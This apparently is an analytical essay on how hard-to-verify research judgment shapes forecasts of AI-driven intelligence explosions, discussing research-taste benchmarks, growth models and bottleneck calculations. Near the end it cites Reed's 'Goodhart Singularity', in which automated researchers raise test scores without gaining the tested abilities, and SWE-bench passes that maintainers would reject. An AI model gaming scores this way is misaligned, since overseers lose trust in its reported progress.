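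*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well models anticipate which earlier work researchers will build on and which problems and methods they will pursue. It doesn't treat popularity as quality. A proposal that matches nothing researchers later did might still be a good idea that they overlooked, so experts compared unmatched AI proposals with unmatched human papers without knowing which were which. The experts judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed, so the models' choices weren't merely different from people's.

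### Learning from past decisions

Even if nobody can score a new research decision in time, developers can train on old decisions whose outcomes are known. Scientific Judge is one example. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides another source of labels. It pairs 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions with the soundness scores that reviewers gave the original papers. ResearchGym (Garikaparthi and colleagues) instead bases its tasks on published papers. Developers could make many more such environments, but these environments cover only problems that already have a metric.

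An AI company's records are better than the public literature because they also show which of its projects failed. Sourbut suggests that models could learn from laboratory notes and interviews with researchers, and that copies of a model could pool experience from more experiments than a person could see in a lifetime. Records of earlier experiments already help models predict the results of new ones.

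Records of past research decisions contain the outcomes of projects that researchers pursued but not of those they turned down, and more data won't fill that gap. A model trained on these records could learn to spot projects likely to fail, but it would have much less evidence about good ideas that everyone rejected. What it learns may also become outdated as the field changes, although Scientific Judge's accuracy held up on papers from the following year.

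Judgment might also improve without special training. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the rapid gains on TasteVal may be a by-product of general progress, since AI companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste. Models on TasteVal also kept about half their efficiency when they couldn't see the metric. More thinking seems to help too. Fable 5's agreement with experts on TASTE rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

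But general progress has so far improved models' judgment of proposals much less than their ability to run experiments. Between late 2025 and summer 2026, the best compute multiplier on TasteVal rose from well below the experts' level to above it. Of the models from roughly the same period that Baig and colleagues tested on TASTE, only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. TASTE is too small to detect modest improvements, and its proposals concern AI safety, where progress is especially hard to measure. A larger test on other kinds of AI research might show a smaller difference.

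## What verifiability changes in intelligence-explosion forecasts

The main models of an intelligence explosion have no variable for verifiability. They estimate when AI will be able to do all of AI research, how much faster research will then go, and whether each improvement will bring the next one sooner. Verifiability affects these estimates because AI seems to be learning faster in the parts of research that have a score than in the parts that don't.

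### The returns to software research

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), begin at the point where AI can do every task in AI research. They suppose that the supply of chips stays fixed from then on. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who improve the software further, but improvements also get harder to find. Davidson and Eth compare the two effects using a single number:

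r = number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles

When software doubles, the number of automated researchers doubles too. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so:

time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | When the formula reaches infinity |
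|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 days | 54 days | 73 days | Never |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Never |
| 1.4 | 25 days | 20 days | 17 days | After 167 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.5 days | After 81 days |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, producing a software intelligence explosion. Physical limits would eventually stop it, but Davidson and Eth see no reason to expect those limits to lie just above human ability. If r is below 1, progress slows, but even at r = 0.7 software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

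Davidson and Eth estimated r from past human research. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements these figures leave out, Davidson and Eth's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers gained computing power for experiments every year and automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would not.

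That range includes both outcomes. The historical estimates also come from fields with clear scores, where researchers can measure how much less computation a program needs to reach the same score. Nobody has a similar record for choosing research directions, so we don't know whether the returns there are as high.

The time needed to check results matters too. With an r of 3, the tenth doubling would take only about 11 hours, so a result that needs a week of training to confirm couldn't contribute to it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time taken to go around the feedback loop, which it calls the generation time, rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Davidson and Eth think training could get quicker as it gets more efficient. For example, developers could use a 30-fold efficiency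 gain to cut a training run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from the group behind AI 2027, also covers the years before full automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. The first ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. The third can lead to superintelligence, meaning AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually every cognitive task.

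Research taste in this model determines how much a company learns from each experiment. Faster coding matters less and less as a company runs short of chips to run its experiments on, whereas better taste makes every experiment more valuable. In the fastest scenarios, improvements in taste are enough by themselves to make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last. The model's developers call this a taste-only singularity. With the supply of chips fixed, the condition for it comes from a short formula:

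growth rate of software ∝ S^(m − β)

Here S is software efficiency, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m is the number of times research taste doubles each time S doubles. Growth speeds up if m is greater than β, so the ratio m/β has the same role as Davidson and Eth's r.

Coding is easy to check, so AI may complete the first stage early. But what happens afterwards depends on taste, which is much harder to check. The model's developers had to estimate how fast taste improves largely from their own judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, has less confidence in the model's forecast of the explosion's speed than in its date for when AI automates coding.

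### Putting TasteVal's result into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this guess with their measurement of experimental taste. They compared each AI system's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 points since. They ran the AI Futures Model 10,000 times with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, changing only this rate.

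| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points for each doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It depends on four assumptions:

- Taste improves as fast in research at the leading AI companies as it does on TasteVal, per ECI point. TasteVal's tasks need only one chip and have quick scores with little noise.
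- The rapid trend since GPT-5.2 continues.
- Other parts of research taste, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- The rest of Kokotajlo's settings are right.

The first assumption is the most important for verifiability. It concerns the rate of improvement, so it could hold even if AI does much worse on real research than on TasteVal. The tests with a hidden metric offer some support for it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier was eight times that of Opus 4.5 when the models could see the metric and more than nine times when they couldn't, so hiding it didn't slow the improvement from one model to the next. But those tests were small, and they don't show what happens when experiments take weeks on thousands of chips.

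The third assumption looks weaker, since models have made less visible progress at judging research proposals. Suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of two equally important skills, running experiments and choosing problems. If skill at running experiments doubled every 4.6 ECI points and skill at choosing problems didn't improve, overall taste would double every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo originally assumed, so the forecast would move later.

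The measurement itself is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes Kokotajlo's 8.

### When part of the work can't go faster

A simpler calculation shows why the hard-to-check parts of research matter so much. Suppose that AI can't speed up a share u of research time, perhaps because nobody has found a way to train the judgment it requires. If everything else goes 50 times faster, a one-year project takes u + (1 − u)/50 years, so:

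total speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/50)

| Share that can't go faster (u) | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 50 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.6× | 5× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 14.5× | 20× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 33.6× | 100× |

Once AI is fast at the checkable work, making it faster there adds little, because the total speed-up can never exceed 1/u. When u is 20%, even infinitely fast AI would raise the total only from 4.6 to 5 times. Halving u to 10% without making AI faster would raise it from 4.6 to 8.5 times. If u stayed fixed, the acceleration would eventually stop.

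Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI systems themselves in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose a system depends on two processes that each use half its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 50 times more efficient would make the whole system only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as running finished models more efficiently, and less with new model designs. This could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts that AI improves less hold back the whole system. Some of the easily verified improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can get at most twice as fast.

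The formula is too pessimistic if experiments can replace some of the judgment. If one in five of an expert's ideas works, compared with one in 50 of an automated researcher's, the automated researcher can match the expert by running ten times as many experiments. Search systems such as AlphaEvolve use this approach, which works well when each trial takes little compute.

When the number of chips is fixed, running ten times as many experiments takes ten times as long unless each one needs less computing power. Companies may have little spare computing power for more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10%.

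Economists often estimate how much each input contributes from its share of spending. Another estimate in the same paper puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If the rest is computing, and computing stays fixed, then 50 times as much research labour would speed up research by:

50^(1/3) = 3.7 times

The same assumption would divide Davidson and Eth's original range for r by three, to between about 0.3 and 1.3. They made a smaller allowance for fixed computing because they expect automated researchers to catch bugs before running experiments, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small models. But experiments on small models may not reveal ideas that work only at large scale, and Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure how well labour can replace computing have been inconclusive.

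Better taste would help with both problems by reducing the number of experiments a company needs, which is why so much of the forecast depends on it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating without any growth in computing or human labour. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

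The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5, which means that making algorithms 10% more efficient adds about 0.6 ECI points. The second must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to increase research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

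For a rough estimate of the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, when its effect on productivity was unclear and may have been close to zero. The gain per point was therefore:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, so the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. An average over the whole period could therefore understate the current figure.

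Their estimate leaves out research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn added it, using TasteVal's rate, the loop became self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI directed all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range. It wouldn't be self-sustaining at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. As in the bottleneck calculation, a modest amount of work that still needs people can change the result.

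Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He expects superhuman AI in highly verifiable fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One of his reasons is that OpenAI's agents are reliable only on short research tasks, while fully automated research would require completing long chains of such tasks.

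Naam also points to diminishing returns. OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each, and its engineers shipped about seven times as much code. But the number of experiments per researcher was only 1.6 times the 2025 average.

The choice of productivity measure can explain much of the difference between these estimates. If the fourfold gain in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues were 1.6-fold instead, the loop strength would be about 0.19, and the loop would have to be five times stronger. This is only an illustration, because the 1.6 comes from a different company and a shorter period. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of progress, because a researcher can learn more from the same number of experiments by choosing them better. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, remains agnostic because the argument relies on so many assumptions.

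The strongest evidence against Naam comes from a later METR study of Anthropic's internal data. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, as Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

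Critics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, where AI presumably helps most. A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout. Naam's estimate now looks harder to defend, but the study doesn't establish that the loop has passed the threshold.

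Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that several forecasters moved their dates earlier after the study. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many of the forecasters were only catching up with what the companies had been reporting for months.

### Other ways to acquire judgment

These models require AI to acquire the necessary research skill, but it does not have to learn that skill from automatic scores. Human researchers develop good judgment without a program to score every decision, so an intelligence explosion could still happen even if AI research turns out to be hard to verify.

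AI systems may gain research judgment through transfer from other work. According to Smith, Patel, who argued the sceptical side against Greenblatt, also thinks AI research closely resembles mathematics. In both fields, a persistent and very capable system can find many results that people have overlooked. Some evidence suggests that AI research judgment is already improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared AI and human choices of the next research step. Claude models from 2025 did better than people 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The test doesn't show whether the skill came from transfer or from direct training.

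Reed doubts that skills transfer this well. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where an engineer may spend a week on an environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. If training on one task greatly improved others, he argues, companies wouldn't need so many of these fixes. But companies might buy them because a direct fix is quicker than waiting for general progress.

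Human feedback is another possibility, but it still requires people. If experts' ratings took up 5% of research time and AI couldn't speed them up, research could never go more than 20 times faster. A model that learned to predict the ratings would remove this limit, though it could also learn the experts' mistakes.

Imitation needs less of the experts' time because companies already have records of decisions those experts made. It may not produce better judgment than the best researchers have, but it wouldn't need to, because a company that could run thousands of fast copies of its best researcher would no longer have to wait for that person's decisions.

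Verifiability mainly affects how soon AI can take over research and how confidently anyone can predict it. If developers can score a skill, they can train it directly and measure their progress. Otherwise, they have to hope that the skill transfers from other training or can be learned from limited human data. They would also struggle to tell whether an automated researcher was ready to work without supervision.

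### From AI research to everything else

Reed denies that automating AI research would soon make AI good at everything else. He uses the term "Goodhart Singularity" for a scenario in which automated researchers in an isolated data centre keep raising scores on their own tests without producing the abilities those tests are supposed to measure.

A common answer to the lack of training data is that future AI will learn from far fewer examples. Reed replies that this doesn't help when there are no examples. He also thinks internal tests would mislead the researchers. He notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench.

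Reed's most fundamental objection is that some of the information a simulator would need doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows exactly what customers will buy or how a rival will respond until they act. He compares this to Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets reveal knowledge no central planner could have. However intelligent the simulator was, it would have to guess these reactions, and an AI trained in the simulation would learn from the guesses.

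The best reply is that automated researchers don't have to teach AI every job in advance. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists expect this to work. AI first automates software research, where results are easiest to check. It then creates training data and environments and uses them to develop a learning method as efficient as a person's. After that, it needs only a little human data or real-world experience to learn a new field.

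Researchers could test such a method without simulating an election. They could develop it on mathematics and programming, for example, and then see how quickly it learned unfamiliar games, scientific instruments and languages. Success would be good evidence that it could learn other things. Reed doubts that a data centre has varied enough problems for this. That is a serious objection to relying on a few benchmarks, but it's less convincing against a large collection of problems that the method has never seen.

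AI companies also sell their models to businesses and can learn from how people use them. Reed accepts that AI could become broadly capable this way, but expects this to require slow, expensive deployment throughout the economy. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much real-world practice AI would need. Reed's bottleneck would cause only a short delay if a new learning method needed a few weeks of practice at each job, but broad superintelligence could arrive long after automated AI research if every field needed years of trial and error.

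Cunningham and colleagues allow for both outcomes by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in their condition for a self-sustaining loop, so AI research could accelerate even if Reed is right. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It might bring rapid advances in mathematics, software and computational chemistry while progress in less predictable work remained slow. But they note that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which could quickly make progress broad.
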